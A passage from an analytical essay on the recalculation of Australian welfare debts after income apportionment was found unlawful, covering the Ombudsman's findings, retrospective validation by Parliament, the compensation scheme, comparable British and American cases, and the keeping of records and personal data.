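| Apportionment | $202.95 | $270.60 |
| Chaplin: ignore income nobody can date | $0 | $0 |
| Tribunal: earned on the last day of the working week | $0 | $473.55 |
| Department: count it when received | $0 | $473.55 |

A senator questioned apportionment in October 2020, and two tribunal decisions in February 2021 required the agency to recalculate debts. That year the agency paused most of its reviews of such debts. In *Lessons in lawfulness*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson (2023), found that the agency had unlawfully apportioned income across fortnights since at least 2003. By the time of that report, the agency and the department accepted this, but their lawyers disagreed about the correct method. Four months later, in *Accountability in Action*, Anderson (2023) reported that about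 108,000 reviews, requests for explanations and potential debts were waiting. The average review had been pending for 427 days, against a target of 49.

To recalculate a case, an official needs a reading to replace the one found to be wrong. Until one is chosen, an agency can release the cases in which every proposed replacement gives the same result.

The courts did not supply the replacement until June 2026. The High Court of Australia treated the statutory calculation as instructions to an official, who must count income in the earliest fortnight in which the material available at the time shows that the person earned, derived or received it. It disagreed with the dissenting judge in the Federal Court, who had thought that the statute must give a "single correct answer" that could not vary with the evidence a decision-maker had.

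This makes the recording date legally relevant. An official with only Chaplin's payslip should count the $473.55 from 7 August. If timesheets later showed that he did the work on 4 and 5 August, an official reviewing the case should count the money in the earlier fortnight. Both decisions would be correct when made, and only a record of what the agency knew on each date could show that.

### Whether the stored facts allowed recalculation

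The Department of Social Services' *Resolution Approach to Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that apportionment may have affected 5.5 million debts, held by about 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion. People had already repaid about 97 percent of these debts. The number actually affected is unknown because the records do not show which debts staff calculated this way, and finding out requires a manual check of each file. If the records had included a field for the calculation method, a single query could have identified the affected debts.

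The agency checked a sample of 970 debts related to employment income and found that apportionment had affected 614 of them, or 63 percent. The files contained enough information to recalculate 409 of the 614. Of these, 272 debts fell, 126 rose and 11 stayed the same. Only 29 fell to zero or below, and the median change was less than $100.

So the stored facts were good enough in two thirds of the affected cases, even under a method that lets officials fall back on the payment date. The Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), however, states that the agency could recalculate only a minority of the cases it sampled. The two accounts may differ because they count different cases, since 409 is 42 percent of all 970 debts, but many of the others did not need recalculating. The sample covers only debts for payments after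 2003, and older files are probably worse. On the other hand, the agency did not ask employers or banks for missing details, which might have allowed it to recalculate more cases.

Asking employers and banks about every debt would have been expensive. The Department of Social Services expected 2.6 million requests, and between 7.5 and 30 hours of work for each recalculation. It estimated the cost to individuals, businesses and community organisations at $1.42 billion, excluding the government's own costs. That is about $260 for each potentially affected debt, well over twice the median change.

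### Parliament validates the old reading

The government changed the law instead. The Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) took effect on 5 December 2025. Under the Act, nothing done earlier is invalid merely because staff apportioned income, and such decisions are treated as always having been valid.

The Act also sets the method for new calculations of employment income from before December 2020. If the available information identifies the fortnight in which the person earned the income, an official must count it in that fortnight. If it shows only the pay period, the official must apportion the income across that period. If it shows neither, the official must use the date of receipt. A new decision based on Chaplin's payslip would therefore split the week's pay into $202.95 and $270.60. The High Court's ruling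 came six months later but concerned the earlier law, so it should govern few new calculations of wages.

People can apply for compensation until 29 January 2027, or in some cases a year later. TasCOSS's *Australian Government* lists the payments: the full amount for debts under $200, then $200 for debts below $2,000, $400 for those below $5,000, and $600 for larger ones. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up the right to take legal action.

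For many people this is more generous than recalculation, since those whose debts were too low can also claim. Others could get much less than recalculation would give them. The sampled debts that fell dropped by about a fifth in total value, and someone whose $7,000 debt should have been a fifth lower would have been overcharged by $1,400. The department responds that large debts usually fell by a smaller share or rose.

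If an agency responded to validation by simply changing the status of apportionment to "lawful", its records would suggest that the agency had been right all along. A two-date record would contain both the Ombudsman's 2023 finding and the 2025 Act, each with its date and the years it concerns. Services Australia's *Information about income apportionment* makes the same distinction, describing the debts as "now valid" although the method was inconsistent with the law at the time.

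The Act does not validate Robodebt, but it defines the scheme by naming the programmes under which the agency raised the debts. Some people in those programmes sent in payslips, and staff probably apportioned many of the wages shown on them. The Parliamentary Library finds it unclear whether the Act validates the resulting debts. To apply either interpretation, the agency would need to know which programme each debt came from and how it was calculated.

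### A British case in which the reading survived

In *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Johnson* (2020), the British government had read a similar rule correctly but still lost. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, is calculated for monthly assessment periods that start from the date of the claim. An automated feed from the tax authority supplies the program with the dates on which employers paid wages. Four single mothers had paydays close to the end of their assessment periods. When a payday fell on a weekend or public holiday, the employer paid early, so two monthly wages counted in one period and none in the next.

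This could cost them money because some claimants have an allowance, which is the amount they can earn each month before their benefit falls. Suppose the allowance is £300, the benefit falls by 63 pence for each pound earned above it, and the monthly wage is £1,000. Two wages paid in separate months reduce the benefit by £882 in total. Two wages paid in the same month reduce it by £1,071, because the claimant can use only one allowance.

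A lower court had tried to solve this by reading the regulations as not tying earnings so strictly to the date of payment. The Court of Appeal rejected that reading but held that the minister had acted irrationally in not dealing with the problem. It was not persuaded by the government's concern about complicating an automated system. In November 2020 the minister amended the regulations so that officials could move a wage into another assessment period.

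In a layered record, *Johnson* would lead to a new version of the legal text, not a new reading of the old one. Because the amendment applied only to the future, this affects which months an agency recalculates. The tax authority's feed already gave the date of each payment, so missing facts were not the obstacle.

### American agencies after Loper Bright

U.S. courts can now overturn an agency's coded reading of a statute more easily. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best, although they may find the agency's view persuasive. A court can therefore reject the reading an agency's program applies to an unclear provision, even if that reading is reasonable, when a claimant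 offers a better one.

A few days later, in *Corner Post*, the Supreme Court held that the six-year period for challenging a federal regulation begins when the regulation harms the challenger, not when the agency issues it. A new company can therefore challenge a rule that is decades old, so old programs are also open to challenge.

The federal Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit applied the change in January 2025, in a case about whether broadband is a "telecommunications service", which the Federal Communications Commission may regulate more strictly. Under *Chevron*, another appeals court had upheld the Commission's view in 2016 that broadband was such a service, and in 2019 had upheld the Commission's opposite view. The Sixth Circuit instead read the statute for itself and set aside the Commission's latest rule.

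An agency can still win a case when courts no longer defer to its reading of the law. In April 2025 the Supreme Court considered a formula that gives hospitals extra money for treating poor patients. The health department counts certain patients only if they were entitled to a welfare payment in the month of their hospital stay, and over 200 hospitals wanted a broader count. The Court analyzed the law itself and agreed with the department, so the department did not have to recalculate its payments.

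*Loper Bright* also has limits. Earlier rulings that relied on *Chevron* remain binding, and some statutes expressly let an agency define a term. Once a court has chosen the best reading, a new administration cannot easily replace it. So although courts may overturn more of American agencies' readings, the agencies may reverse themselves less often.

### Reopening old decisions and paying for the error

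Even if a computer can recalculate every old debt overnight, people still have to decide whether the agency ought to reopen them. Under Australia's internal instructions, published as *Payslips and apportionment of employment income*, the department's head was not expected to start reviews of historical debts, so in practice people had to ask for one. Anderson criticised this as inflexible. Most people had no reason to ask, because they did not know how the agency had calculated their debt.

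People who had already appealed could be even worse off. The agencies told Anderson that they could not review a debt again once a tribunal had decided it. Someone who had challenged a debt and lost might therefore get nothing, while someone who had never complained could still ask for a review.

The case for leaving old decisions alone is that people need finality and that reopening can hurt them. Almost a third of the recalculated Australian debts went up. Anderson suggested that the agency consider waiving new or larger debts that it found only because it was correcting its own mistake. The department objected to broader waivers because taxpayers would be refunding money that people owed.

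The one-way correction seems fairest when a person reported everything accurately and the agency alone chose the wrong reading. The case for it is weaker when the person also gave wrong figures, as Chaplin did. In the benefit case, the claimant reported nothing wrong and received the extra 50 because the agency changed its mind, so there is a good argument for waiving the 75. The record should then show both the overpayment calculated under the court's reading and the agency's dated decision to waive it, because entering the debt as zero would hide the cost of the waiver.

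A record also cannot settle whether a legislature should validate a reading that was unlawful. Australia's Parliament has the power to pass retrospective laws. The argument for using that power was that most debts would have existed anyway and that recalculating them would have taken staff away from current claims. But the Parliamentary Library found no clear justification for retrospective validation in the bill's explanatory memorandum, and the charity Anglicare Australia objected that validation denied people proper consideration of their cases. The European Court of Human Rights allows a state to pass a retrospective law to influence a pending case only on compelling grounds of general interest.

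Criminal convictions are the hardest cases. The Australian government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions had been affected by apportionment, and in late 2023 two people with affected convictions were in custody. In its *Submission Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment Technical Changes No.2 Bill 2025*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman warned that the bill did not appear to address convictions directly. People found guilty of fraud over a debt cannot use the compensation scheme for that debt.

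### Keeping the facts or deleting them

An old debt can be recalculated only if somebody has kept the facts, but the GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. The possibility that a court will change the law is not a sufficient reason on its own to keep data, because it could justify keeping everything about everyone for ever.

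The purpose can be more specific while the agency can still recover a debt or the person can still challenge it. In Australia, however, the six-year limit for suing over a debt starts only when an officer learns of the debt or should have learned of it. Chaplin's debt concerned wages from 2014 and 2015, and the agency raised it in 2019. An agency that can discover debts indefinitely has no obvious date for deleting the evidence. A legislature could set a date after which the agency can no longer claim the debt and the person can no longer appeal, and the agency could then delete the details.

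Until that date, the agency can reduce what it holds. It might calculate the result under every recorded reading and then delete the shift dates, but this would fail as soon as a court adopted a reading nobody had recorded. Returning the details to the claimant would protect privacy better but make the claimant responsible for keeping payslips for decades, which is the burden Robodebt placed on people. A restricted archive, which staff can open only for a review and which logs every access, seems the better compromise. The risk of theft remains and grows with the number of people in the archive, so the agency might keep only totals for steady earners, for whom the readings usually agree.

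An agency can delete personal details and still keep an append-only log if it stores the details separately and puts only a reference to them in the log. When it deletes the details, it should log the deletion with its date and legal basis. A later reviewer can then tell that the agency once had the shift dates and removed them, rather than never having asked for them.
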